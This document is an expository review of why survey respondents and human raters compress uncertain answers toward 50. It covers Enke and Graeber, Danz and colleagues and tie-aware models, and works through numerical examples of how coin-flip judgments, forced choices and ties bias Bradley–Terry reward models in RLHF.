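Differences in definition account for more of the gap. Suppose a respondent has only a vague sense that the chance is neither very low nor very high, and answers 50. Kleinjans and van Soest would attribute the answer to rounding, while Gouret would call it uninformative if it clashed with the person's range. Because Kleinjans and van Soest allow only 50s to be uninformative, they treat an uninformative 20 as a belief between 15 and 25 at the widest.

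The samples also differ, but this is unlikely to explain the conflicting results. The Health and Retirement Study covers people over 50, while Gouret's surveys covered adults of all ages. Gouret left out about a quarter of the people surveyed because they never gave a lowest and highest value, mostly because they said they didn't know. Including them would probably have raised his share of empty answers.

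Running both methods on the inheritance question can't settle the matter, because one method asks for a lowest and highest value, and a yes-or-no event has neither. The estimates do agree that the problem is worst for events people know little about, where most of the 50s probably carry almost no information. People give few 50s when asked about their own inheritances, so the problem is smaller there.

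### Uncertainty or low effort

None of these methods shows why people give round answers. McMahon, Petersen and Rholes studied the reasons in *Rounding Up* (2026). In their experiment, 293 people made more than 17,000 forecasts of inflation in a simulated economy and earned more for accurate ones. They forecast a quantity rather than a probability, so no answer was equivalent to "fifty-fifty". Participants answered in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and about half of their forecasts were multiples of 10, which the researchers counted as round.

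The researchers randomly made some of the simulated economies more volatile, which made inflation harder for anyone to predict. Separately, they randomly assigned participants to see a plain numerical forecast from the central bank, a forecast with a range of possible outcomes, or no forecast. They varied the forecast to change how hard the task felt without changing the economy.

Volatile economies raised the share of round forecasts by about 6 or 7 percentage points, though mostly in the first of two sessions. The lack of a plain forecast raised the share by 9 points for the next period and 12 points for the period after. McMahon and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the task explains more of the rounding than volatility does. However, a central bank forecast of, say, 23 basis points also gives people an unround number to copy, so they could round less without finding the task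 any easier.

Participants also gave a range around each forecast. When their range was one standard deviation wider than usual for them, they were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to round, so rounding is a weak sign of uncertainty. Round forecasts were about 9 basis points less accurate, and stated uncertainty accounted for only 15 to 30 percent of that gap. McMahon and colleagues suggest that people who round may have thought less about the forecast or used a cruder picture of the economy. They doubt the cause was simple carelessness, because inaccurate forecasts cost participants money.

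Survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York support the same conclusion. In their first month, 45 percent of respondents gave an inflation forecast that was a multiple of 5 percent, compared with 30 percent after ten months of answering the same question. New respondents' round forecasts were almost 7 percentage points higher than other forecasts, a gap that shrank by more than half within a year. Forecasts that were not round hardly changed.

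This casts doubt on the interval method's assumption that a respondent's belief is close to the number they give. If a new respondent says 10 percent mainly because the question is hard, an interval from 7.5 to 12.5 may not include the forecast they would give a few months later.

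## Laboratory experiments where the right answer is known

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the true probability, so they can measure compression directly. If a computer picks a red urn with probability 80 percent and people keep answering 70, their answers are 10 points too close to the middle. Researchers can also identify some of the causes by changing one feature of the task at a time.

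In some of these experiments, people have to work out a probability from clues, so an answer of 70 may be an arithmetic mistake. In others, the experimenter tells them the probability and asks them to report it, so someone who has read "8 in 10", understands the question and still answers 70 is hedging.

### Why an unsure person might shrink an answer

A simple formula describes the drift toward the middle:

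report = λ × own estimate + (1 − λ) × default

The default is the answer a person would give without thinking about the problem. The weight on the person's estimate, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and is lower when the estimate is noisier. With an estimate of 90 percent, a default of 50 percent and λ = 0.6, the person reports 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 percent. An estimate of 10 percent becomes 26, and an estimate of 50 percent stays at 50.

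*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) derives this formula by modeling a person who reasons imperfectly. Thinking about a problem gives this person a noisy impression of the right answer, like an estimate from a small sample. The person combines this impression with the default by Bayes's rule, which weights each by how much information it carries. If the impression is worth six observations and the default is worth four, λ is 6/(6 + 4), or 0.6. If a harder problem leaves an impression worth only two observations and the default is still worth four, λ is one-third, and an estimate of 90 becomes 63.

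Shrinking an answer like this can be sensible. Suppose true chances are scattered around 50, as the default assumes. An impression of 90 is then more likely to be too high than too low, because chances near 50 are more common than chances near 100. With six observations' worth of information, a person who reports the raw impression is typically off by about 18 points, and a person who shrinks it is off by about 14. But the benefit depends on a suitable default, and 50 is a very poor one for the chance of dying in a plane crash.

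Shrinking answers toward 50 hurts an analyst who has many of them, as analysts usually do. Raw impressions err in both directions, so the errors largely cancel when the analyst averages a hundred of them, but a pull toward 50 that everybody shares remains in the average. If the true chance is 90 and λ is 0.6, the average report settles at about 74 however many people answer.

Shrinking can also make two groups appear to disagree. Suppose both have evidence for 90 percent, but one group is surer of its reasoning and has a λ of 0.8. Its members report 82 while the others report 74, so the surer group looks more convinced that the event will happen. For an event with a 10 percent chance, the surer group reports 18 while the others report 26, so it looks less convinced. Enke and Graeber warn that some of the differences between demographic groups in surveys of economic expectations could arise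 this way.

The averages can follow the formula even if no individual shrinks their answer. If 60 percent of people report 90 and the rest pick random numbers that average 50, the average is again 74. Enke and Graeber accept both interpretations of their model. Average answers cannot distinguish them, just as they could not distinguish a forecaster who says 70 and 30 from one who says 50 on a random half of the questions.

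### The same pull on rating scales

Enke and Graeber connect their default to an older finding. In *The Central Tendency of Judgment* (1910), the psychologist Harry Hollingworth described how people who judge a series of sizes overestimate the small ones and underestimate the large ones. Their estimates shifted toward the middle of the series they had seen, which need not be the middle of a printed scale. A rater who has just read a hundred mostly good chatbot responses may therefore drift toward 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 rather than toward 3.

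Igor Douven's *A Bayesian perspective on Likert scales and central tendency* (2018) offers an explanation of the bias on Likert scales, the numbered scales common in questionnaires. On his account, a rater's beliefs are spread over several points of the scale, and the rater has to turn them into a single answer. For example, a rater might think a response deserves a 5 with probability 60 percent, a 4 with 20 percent, a 3 with 10 percent, and a 2 or a 1 with 5 percent each. The most likely rating is 5, but the average is 4.25, so a rater who rounds the average to the nearest whole number gives a 4.

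This explanation doesn't require raters to have a default answer. Nothing lies above 5, so doubt about a top rating can only lower the average, and doubt about a bottom rating can only raise it. Even raters with no preference for the middle of the scale would therefore avoid its ends when unsure. The 4 in the example is an honest summary of what the rater believes, but a developer can't distinguish it from a 4 given by a rater who was certain.

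### Doubt and difficulty

Enke and Graeber tested their model in online experiments with more than 3,000 participants. In one task, a computer chose between two bags, A and B, each containing 100 red and blue balls, and drew one or more balls from the chosen bag. Participants knew each bag's contents, its chance of being chosen, and the colors of the drawn balls. They then estimated the chance that the computer had chosen bag A, and a more accurate estimate gave them better odds of winning $10. For example, if bag A has a 30 percent chance of being chosen and contains 90 red balls, while bag B contains 10, a single red ball has a 79 percent chance of having come from bag A.

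On the next screen, participants stated how certain they were that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of their own. Enke and Graeber call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty, so someone who is 70 percent certain has a cognitive uncertainty of 30 percent. This is doubt about one's own reasoning, not about which bag the computer chose. Someone who doesn't know which bag it chose can still be quite sure that the right answer is exactly 50 percent. Participants expressed some doubt about 93 percent of their answers.

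The slope in the table is how many points the average answer rises when the right answer rises by one point. It would be 1 if people answered correctly. The average answers follow from Enke and Graeber's estimates.

| Cognitive uncertainty | Slope | Average answer when 10 is right | Average answer when 90 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.71 | 27 | 83 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 31 | 70 |

Doubtful people compressed their answers more, as the model predicts. But people who reported no doubt still fell well short of a slope of 1. Even at 50 percent uncertainty, reported doubt accounts for less than half of the total compression. The median answer among the less doubtful half of responses was fairly close to correct, so a minority of badly wrong answers probably flattens the average.

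When the same problem came up twice, people reported similar doubt both times (correlation 0.68), and those with more doubt changed their answers more. But the correlation between doubt and the size of the error was only 0.17, so a person's stated doubt is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is wrong.

Careless participants might both report doubt and give middling answers, without the doubt affecting the answers. Enke and Graeber reply that the slope keeps falling as doubt rises from slight to severe, which carelessness would not obviously produce. Their better evidence comes from experiments that made the task harder. In one, they randomly assigned some participants to see arithmetic expressions instead of plain percentages, such as (7 × 6 / 2 − 11)% for 10%. These participants reported 48 percent more doubt, and their answers were clearly more compressed. In another, the share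 of red balls varied at random within a known range, which left the right answer unchanged but again raised doubt and compression. So difficulty causes compression, whether or not people's awareness of it plays a part.

The model does not explain the value of the default, which Enke and Graeber estimate at 52 percent in both sets of belief experiments. If people start by dividing the chances evenly among the possibilities, the default should fall toward 10 percent when there are ten possibilities instead of two. Enke and Graeber tested this and got mixed results.

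### When payment pulls answers toward 50

The $10 prize may have caused some of the compression in the bag experiments. Economists usually pay participants for accuracy so that they will think hard and answer honestly. Under the older quadratic scoring rule, the payment falls with the square of the error. A cautious person can make that payment less variable by answering nearer to 50, and economists long blamed this caution for middling answers. The binarized scoring rule, which Enke and Graeber used, avoids the problem in theory. The error changes only the chance of winning a fixed prize, so anyone who wants the best chance of winning should answer truthfully, however cautious they are.

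The chance of winning is 1 minus the modern Brier score of the answer. A person who reports a chance *q* that the red urn was chosen wins with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if it was red and 1 − *q*² if it was blue. The table shows this calculation for a true chance of 80 percent.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
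| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Someone who honestly reports 80 wins 84 percent of the time (0.8 × 96 plus 0.2 × 36). Reporting 70 lowers this to 83 percent, but raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36 to 51 percent. A person who doesn't combine the two columns correctly, or who dislikes the thought of doing badly if the urn is blue, may find 70 more attractive. The temptation grows near the ends of the scale. With a true chance of 99 percent, reporting 89 instead of 99 raises the chance of winning in the unlikely case from 2 to 21 percent and lowers it in the likely case by little more than 1 percentage point.

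Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people give in to this temptation. Over ten rounds, they told undergraduates the chance that a computer had picked the red urn (20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 percent) and asked them to state that chance. The students could win $8. Every student read that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning, but groups of about 60 received different amounts of further information. A false report is any answer other than the chance the student had been told.

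| What the students saw | All false reports | False reports when the chance was not 50 | Of these, toward 50 | Of these, toward the nearer end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of winning for each answer | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| The same odds and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| A description of the rule without the odds | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| No details of the rule | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

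The last three columns are percentages of all answers for chances other than 50. The two right-hand columns leave out false reports that were on the wrong side of 50. Students who saw the odds gave false reports about twice as often as those who saw no details, and gave false reports that erred toward 50 nearly five times as often. Only 15 percent of the students who saw the odds answered correctly in every round, compared with half of those who saw no details. The average false report from students who saw the odds was off by about 17 points.

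The calculator gave the overall chance of winning for any answer, so students did not have to combine the columns themselves. Danz and colleagues estimate that difficulty with this step explains about a quarter of the false reports for chances other than 50. About 38 percent would have occurred anyway, through confusion or carelessness. The remaining 37 percent came from something else about the odds. Some students wrote afterwards that they had answered 50 to guarantee a 75 percent chance of winning. A separate test of the students' willingness to take risks did not predict who hedged.

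Danz and colleagues asked 162 other participants to choose a pair of lottery tickets from a list that copied the scoring rule. The list showed only the odds and didn't mention guesses or beliefs. When the red ticket had a 20 percent chance of counting, 51 percent chose a pair nearer the middle than the best one, and 20 percent erred in the opposite direction. So pairs nearer the middle appeal to people for reasons unrelated to being unsure of a belief.

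The rule can also make answers cluster at exactly 50. In later guesses, the students saw balls drawn from the urn and had to update their answers. When the right answer was moderately far from 50, students who saw the odds answered exactly 50 in 11.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.9 percent for students who saw no details.

The strength of the pull varies with the true chance, so the shrinkage formula with a single λ does not quite fit. Danz and colleagues estimate a weight on the true value of about 0.71 for chances of 20 and 80 percent, and about 0.85 for 30 and 70 percent. An analyst who stretched all the answers by the same factor would therefore correct some too little and others too much.

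Danz and colleagues see growing bias toward the centre, but one of the experiments fits that interpretation less well. Another group of students was not told the odds at first but learned after each round what chance of winning their answers had earned. Their false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. For chances other than 50 percent, false reports toward the nearer end rose from 15.4 to 27.5 percent of answers, while those toward 50 rose only from 3.1 to 8.7 percent. The feedback evidently made students less truthful, though mostly not by moving their answers toward the middle.

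### A changed conclusion about gender and competition

Danz and colleagues then repeated a well-known 2007 experiment by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund. Participants add up numbers and choose between a fixed payment per correct answer and a tournament that pays only the best of four people. Niederle and Vesterlund found that men entered the tournament more often than women who performed equally well, partly because the men were more confident of winning.

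In the repeat, students stated their chances of ranking first, second, third and fourth, and only some saw the odds under the scoring rule. Among those who did not, women put their chance of ranking first 15 percentage points lower than men with similar performance. Women were also 26 points less likely to enter the tournament, and this gap fell to 15 points after controlling for stated chances. So confidence appeared to explain a good part of the gap in entry, as it had in 2007.

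Among students who saw the odds, men and women differed in stated confidence by only 4 points, which could easily have been chance. The gap in tournament entry was 36 points before controlling for confidence and 38 points after. An economist with only these data would conclude that confidence had nothing to do with the gap. The difference in stated confidence was probably small because the men's beliefs were more lopsided, so a pull toward the centre changed their answers more.

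However, the two groups had only 74 and 68 students. The 11-point difference between the two confidence gaps is about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could have produced it. The example shows how the bias can reverse a conclusion, but it is weak evidence that the bias did so here.

### Later tests of the payment effect

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa, 2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias toward the centre. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it can't show that new participants would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to test that with 140 people at a conference, using questions about the UK National Lottery, but only eight took part.

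*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) tested ways of asking people online to report chances that the experimenters had set. Paying for accuracy with the binarized scoring rule took more time and effort than not paying for accuracy, and it led to larger errors. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a review of the wider literature, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

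In *Replication*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) closely repeated the experiment that introduced the binarized rule and upheld the original results, which supports the rule. But that experiment compared the binarized rule with the quadratic one, so it could be the better of the two and still be worse than not showing people the odds. Danz and colleagues also tested the quadratic rule and found that giving people information about the payments again raised false reports for chances other than 50 percent, from 26 to 39 percent.

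The scoring rule cannot explain all of Enke and Graeber's results. Without paying for accuracy, they also asked people to estimate the chance that an investment in the S&P 500 share index would be worth less than some amount a year later. People who were less sure of their answers again gave answers closer to 50, although Enke and Graeber could compare them only with historical frequencies, not with a true chance. In the bag experiments, compression increased when the arithmetic got harder, even though the payment rule stayed the same.

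### Luck, knowledge and simpler questions

People also give answers closer to 50 percent when they think luck plays a larger part. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 75 basketball fans about three upcoming professional games. Some fans read that the Chicago Bulls would play the Detroit Pistons on March 21 and gave the Bulls a 72 percent chance on average. Others read that the teams would meet on three dates, including March 21, which reminded them that results vary from game to game. They gave the Bulls a 63 percent chance of winning the March 21 game. Across the three games, answers were about 18 percentage points from 50 when fans saw a single date and 13 when they saw a list of dates.

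Fans learned nothing new about the teams from the list of dates, but Tannenbaum and colleagues argue that it changed how much they trusted their impression of the teams to predict the result. Survey researchers use the word "epistemic" differently, but Tannenbaum and colleagues use it for uncertainty about an answer that is knowable in principle, like the capital of California. The more epistemic a question is in this sense, the further people's answers are from 50.

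In the formula, a fan who sees more luck in basketball puts less weight on the difference between the teams. A person who believes that luck decides many games should give an answer near the middle, so such an answer isn't necessarily hedging. It isn't necessarily a mistake either, because Tannenbaum and colleagues found that more extreme answers could improve resolution at the expense of calibration. People are often already overconfident, especially on trivia questions.

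Confusion about the task also leads people to answer 50. In *Simple Belief Elicitation* (Schlag and Tremewan, 2020), 168 people played a game in which each chose between a safe and a risky option. Half then stated the chance that a randomly chosen player had picked the risky option. They were paid by a method named after the economist Edi Karni, in which a random number decides whether the prize depends on the other player's choice or on a lottery. In theory, this method rewards honesty. The other half guessed how many of 20 players had picked the risky option and won €2 if they were exactly right.

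With the Karni method, 27 percent answered exactly 50. With the simpler question, only 5 percent said 10 out of 20, even though that answer covers every belief from about 48 to 52 percent. The simpler question took people 56 seconds, including the time to read the instructions, compared with 162 seconds for the Karni method. Under the Karni method, 45 percent of people who got every question wrong on a short reasoning test answered 50, compared with 22 percent of everyone else.

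But the answers to the simpler question were no more accurate, missing the actual share of players by 26 points on average, compared with 24 under the Karni method. Similarly, in the Dutch survey experiment, a line on the screen reduced the number of 50s but did not improve average estimates of rare risks. The simpler method also changed the wording, from the chance for one person to a count out of 20. Surveys get fewer 50s when they ask about a population instead of an individual, so the easier payment rule may not explain the whole drop in 50s.

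Schlag and Tremewan found a smaller effect in a task with a known answer. A computer randomly chose one of two urns, one with nine purple balls and one green, the other with the colours reversed. It drew a ball, showed it and put it back. The chance that the next ball from that urn has the same colour is 82 percent, or 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1. Under the Karni method 33 percent of people answered 50, compared with 21 percent for the simpler question, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. But more people got the problem right with the simpler question. Some of those who still answered 50 may have been sincere, since someone who ignores the ball they were shown should think the two colours equally likely.

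### From urns to paid annotators

People who rate chatbot responses for an hourly wage or a fixed fee per item are not paid according to a scoring rule, so the false reports by Danz and colleagues' students tell us little about them. Those reports are more relevant when a project pays raters for agreement. Suppose that raters earn a bonus whenever their rating is within one point of the group's consensus on a scale of 1 to 5. One rater thinks that the consensus will be 5 with probability 45 percent, 4 or 3 with 20 percent each, 2 with 10 percent and 1 with 5 percent. The rater's best guess is 5, but a rating of 5 would earn the bonus only 65 percent of the time, while a rating of 4 would earn it 85 percent of the time.

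The effect of difficulty is more likely to carry over. Enke and Graeber recruited paid online workers, a group from which AI developers also draw raters, and compression rose when they made the problems harder. If raters respond the same way, they will pull their ratings toward the middle most strongly on long or technical responses, where their judgments are least certain. No single correction would then suit a whole dataset. Developers could ask raters how sure they are, which costs little, but the weak link between doubt and error in the bag experiments suggests this would identify few bad ratings.

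The slopes of 0.71 and 0.50 come from problems about bags of balls and can't be used to estimate the slope for ratings of legal or medical advice. More than half of the people who tried to join the bag experiments failed comprehension or attention checks and did not take part, so compression might be greater in a less selective rating project. Each bag problem also had one correct answer, whereas a rater comparing two chatbot responses may be right to call a tie.

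Many projects make raters choose response A or response B, with no middle answer to drift toward. If a rater is unsure, it shows only over many pairs, when their choices split more evenly than the quality of the responses warrants.

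## What unsure answers do to a reward model in theory

If a rater has to choose between response A and response B, a guess looks just like a considered choice. Developers usually convert such choices into scores with a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, every response has a reward, r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

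P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function, σ, turns a gap of any size into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent, 1 gives 73 percent, 2 gives 88 percent and 4 gives 98 percent. Developers train a reward model by adjusting it until its probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters prefer A in 88 percent of comparisons, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 88/12, or about 2.

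The Bradley-Terry formula allows for honest mistakes. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it by assuming that each rater sees the difference in quality between two responses with some random error. Raters then often choose the worse response when the two are close in quality and rarely when they are far apart. A rater who hasn't read the responses doesn't fit this pattern, because they are as likely to be wrong about an easy pair as about a hard one.

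### When some choices are coin flips

Suppose that a share *u* of the judgments are coin flips and the rest follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the true gap is Δ, raters prefer the better response at a rate of

(1 − *u*)σ(Δ) + *u*/2.

With a true gap of 2 and no coin flips, the better response wins 88 percent of the time. If 30 percent of the judgments are coin flips, that rate falls to 0.7 × 88 + 15, or 77 percent, and the fitted gap is only 1.19. The rate can't go above 85 percent even if one response is infinitely better than the other, so no gap fitted to direct comparisons of two responses can exceed about 1.73.

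Large gaps shrink by a bigger proportion than small ones, so the fitted gaps no longer add up. Suppose C is 2 points better than B, and B is 2 points better than A, so C is 4 points better than A. Fitted separately, the comparisons give a gap of 1.19 for each neighbouring pair and 1.64 between A and C. A reward model has to give each response a single score, so it cannot match all three gaps. With equal numbers of each comparison, it places neighbouring responses 0.98 apart. This puts C 1.96 above A, which is more than the limit of 1.73 for a pair fitted on its own.

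Careful raters with poor judgment instead shrink every gap between scores by the same factor. Sun and colleagues describe a rater's ability with a number β that multiplies each gap, so a group with β = 0.5 halves every gap, large or small. The gap between answers A and C still equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues described an influential early system that corrected for random choices. They trained software to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using contractors' choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They assumed that 10 percent of the choices were random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is extreme. The correction recovers the true gap if the assumed share is right. If 30 percent of the choices are random, a true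 gap of 2 comes out as 1.36, and if none are, it comes out as 2.49.

### When raters guess more on some topics

If *u* is the same for every pair, the better response still gets the higher reward, because raters prefer it more than half the time. The size of the gap between the two rewards also matters. Training penalises the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so a smaller gap changes that behaviour less. Developers can offset much of this effect by reducing the penalty.

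A single penalty can't fix the problem if raters guess more on some topics than on others. Suppose raters guess at random on 60 percent of tax law comparisons and 10 percent of recipe comparisons. If the true reward gap is 3 between two tax answers and 1 between two recipes, the fitted gaps are 0.76 and 0.89, so training pushes harder for the better recipe than for the better tax answer.

If raters guess more often on some kinds of pairs than on others, a reward model can learn to rank two responses in the wrong order. Suppose accuracy is worth 3 points and a friendly tone is worth 1. Because accuracy is hard to check, raters guess at random on 60 percent of the pairs that differ only in accuracy, but on only 10 percent of those that differ only in tone. A reward model trained on these pairs assigns 0.76 points to accuracy and 0.89 to friendliness, so it scores a friendly wrong answer above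 a curt accurate one. Direct comparisons between these two kinds of answers could correct the error if the data contain enough of them.

Differences between annotators do less harm when the developer assigns pairs at random. If everyone has the same tastes, three raters who always guess and seven who never do have the same average effect as ten who each guess 30 percent of the time. But random assignment doesn't help if everyone guesses more often on tax law than on other topics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that the same annotator may be highly reliable on some types of request and much less so on others.

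### Adding ties to the model

The Bradley–Terry model leaves no room for ties. In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended it with a number θ, which is at least 1 and is higher when raters call more ties:

P(A preferred) = σ(Δ − ln θ)

P(B preferred) = σ(−Δ − ln θ)

P(tie) = the remainder

In the Rao-Kupper model, a judge who perceives only a very small difference between two responses calls a tie. When the model's tie parameter, θ, is 3, equally good responses tie half the time. If their rewards differ by 2, raters prefer the better response 71 percent of the time, call a tie 25 percent and prefer the worse one 4 percent.

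Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out what happens when raters like these have to choose a winner. They assume that someone who would have called a tie picks at random. In the example, the better response then wins about 83 percent of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of 1.61 instead of 2. The general formula is

fitted gap = Δ + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))].

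The logarithm always shrinks the gap toward zero, but never by more than ln[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.51 when θ is 3. The table compares this bias with the effect of coin flips.

| True gap | Fitted gap with 30% coin flips | Fitted gap with ties split at random (θ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 1.64 | 3.51 |
| 6 | 1.72 | 5.49 |

Splitting ties does little damage to large gaps, because these raters guess only when the responses seem close.

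The claim that forced choices cause bias assumes that raters split ties at random. Rao and Kupper's reasoning suggests that a rater who perceives a tiny advantage for A might instead call a tie if allowed to, but choose A if not. If everyone did this, the Bradley–Terry formula would hold exactly and there would be no bias. Real raters probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

A tie button doesn't remove the bias by itself. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the practice of counting a tie as half a win for each side. On average, this gives the same 83 percent as random choices, so the fitted gap is still 1.61. To recover the true gap, developers also need a model that gives ties their own probability.

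### Experiments with tie-aware training

Liu and colleagues' experiments modestly support tie-aware training. In a simulation with known rewards, it reduced the average error in the estimated gaps between rewards by only 0.02 to 0.04 points compared with the ordinary model.

Liu and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It measures a response's reward by how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began. They added a correction for the bias and trained a very small model on human preference data from the AI company Anthropic, which contained no ties. The share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly rose from 53 percent to between 56 and 60 percent, depending on θ. The theory doesn't predict this improvement, because the bias shrinks gaps without reversing them.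 The published correction also appears to work in the wrong direction. It enlarges the model's gap before comparing it with the raters' choices, so the fitted gap ends up too small. With θ = 3, a true gap of 2 would be fitted as about 1.28.

Liu and colleagues had no suitable human data with ties, so they had two language models mark ties in Anthropic's data. One marked 847 of more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and the other marked 3,553. The advantage of tie-aware training grew with the share of ties in the training data and was clearest when every pair was a tie, which is unlike any realistic dataset.

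Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, ran a cleaner test on translation and summarisation. For each sentence in the translation tests, a model wrote 32 translations and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary training, with the slightly better translation as the winner, made the results worse. Tie-aware training, which treats these pairs as ties, did about as well as training on the clear pairs alone and kept the model closer to its original behaviour.

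Training on tied pairs also taught the model to recognise ties. At one training setting, an ordinary model trained only on clear pairs identified 33 percent of new ties, while a tie-aware model trained on both kinds identified 72 percent. The tie-aware model was less accurate on clear pairs, at 75 percent compared with the ordinary model's 87 percent. Since Chen and colleagues selected tied pairs for their similar quality, the results don't show what happens when raters call a tie because they can't judge the pair.

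More recent work also gives ties their own probability. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses the Rao–Kupper model to turn a tournament between a language model's arguments into rewards for training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to seven answers, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", with a middle answer for responses that are about equal. Its reward model learns the size of the gap between each answer and the next from the data.

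### Three answers behind one tie button

A rater may click "tie" because the responses are equally good, because they can't tell which is better, or because they haven't looked. Only the first is good evidence about the gap. With θ = 3, raters call a tie 50 percent of the time when the gap is 0 and only 5 percent of the time when it is 4, so a tie is a strong sign that the gap is small. Someone who hasn't looked, or who can't follow either response, is equally likely to click "tie" whatever the gap. "Can't tell" can be weak evidence of a small gap if the rater understood both responses and found the choice close.

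These ties need different treatment. In the table, the true gap is 2. The developer either counts each tie as half a win or discards it, then fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

| Why raters click "tie" | Fitted gap if ties count as half a win | Fitted gap without the ties |
|---|---|---|
| The responses seem equally good (θ = 3) | 1.61 | 2.80 |
| 30% can't tell or didn't look | 1.19 | 2.00 |

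Discarding ties recovers the true gap if they are uninformative, but exaggerates it if raters really judged the two answers equal. If raters use the same button for both kinds of tie, the developer doesn't know whether to discard them.

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to click "tie" if two clips looked about the same and "can't tell" if a clip was confusing or hard to evaluate. The researchers counted each tie as half a win for each side and discarded the "can't tell" answers. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of tests for this kind of training, also lets its simulated teachers either call two clips equally good or skip the pair. By contrast, raters in Afsharrad and colleagues' model give the same middle answer whether they find the responses about equal or are unsure.

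Ties can also depend more on the question than on who is answering it. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous chatbots, roughly 30 to 40 percent of the judgments in three public datasets are ties. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found ties more likely on very easy requests and highly objective ones, but hardly more likely between chatbots with similar ratings. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings made predictions of later results slightly more accurate. The visitors may still have been right that the responses were equally good, but such ties may reveal little about the chatbots, because even a weak chatbot can answer an easy question well.

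### Sliders

Some projects ask raters to score each response from 0 to 100. A score of 50 is as ambiguous here as in a survey, and it may also come from a rater who never moved a slider that started in the middle.

Raters who habitually answer 50 pull the average toward the middle, as in the shrinkage formula with a default of 50. If 30 percent of raters always answer 50 and the rest give one response 90 on average and another 20, the overall averages are 78 and 29, so the gap falls from 70 points to 49. Every gap shrinks by the same 30 percent, so there is no upper limit as there is with coin flips, and a developer who knows the share of raters who always answer 50 can recover the original gaps exactly.

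Answering 50 when unsure does more harm if raters do it more often on some topics than on others. Suppose that 60 percent of raters give 50 to a tax answer that deserves 90, 10 percent give 50 to a recipe that deserves 75, and the rest give the deserved scores. The tax answer then averages 66 and the recipe 72.5, so a reward model trained on the averages would score the recipe higher.

### Whether more data solves the problem

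Random errors average out in a large sample, even when raters see each pair only once, because the reward model pools evidence from similar responses. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model converges on the true rewards, up to a constant that doesn't affect the gaps between them. But the proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. If 30 percent of them flip coins, the estimate of a true gap of 2 converges on 1.19 as data accumulates. A developer who knows the exact share of coin flips can correct for this, but needs about three and a half times as many comparisons to measure the gap as precisely as if no one flipped coins.

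Sun and colleagues also argue that the size of the gaps is unimportant, because a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. This is right if a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a correct ranking is also enough for training to improve the language model. It also proves that, with certain ways of measuring the reward model's errors, reversing a constant share of the labels does not change which reward model fits best. Coin flips on 30 percent of pairs amount to reversing 15 percent of the labels, so this result covers them as long as the share is constant.

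But a model can improve on its starting point and still end up much worse than if it had been trained on accurate rewards. Suppose one writing style always produces responses 2 points better than the current ones. Another produces responses 6 points better half the time and no better otherwise, so it averages 3. If raters compare both with the current responses and 30 percent of the raters answer at random, the fitted rewards average 1.19 for the first style and 0.86 for the second. Training that has to choose one style for all requests will choose the first, which is worse on average, even though the reward model ranks every response correctly.

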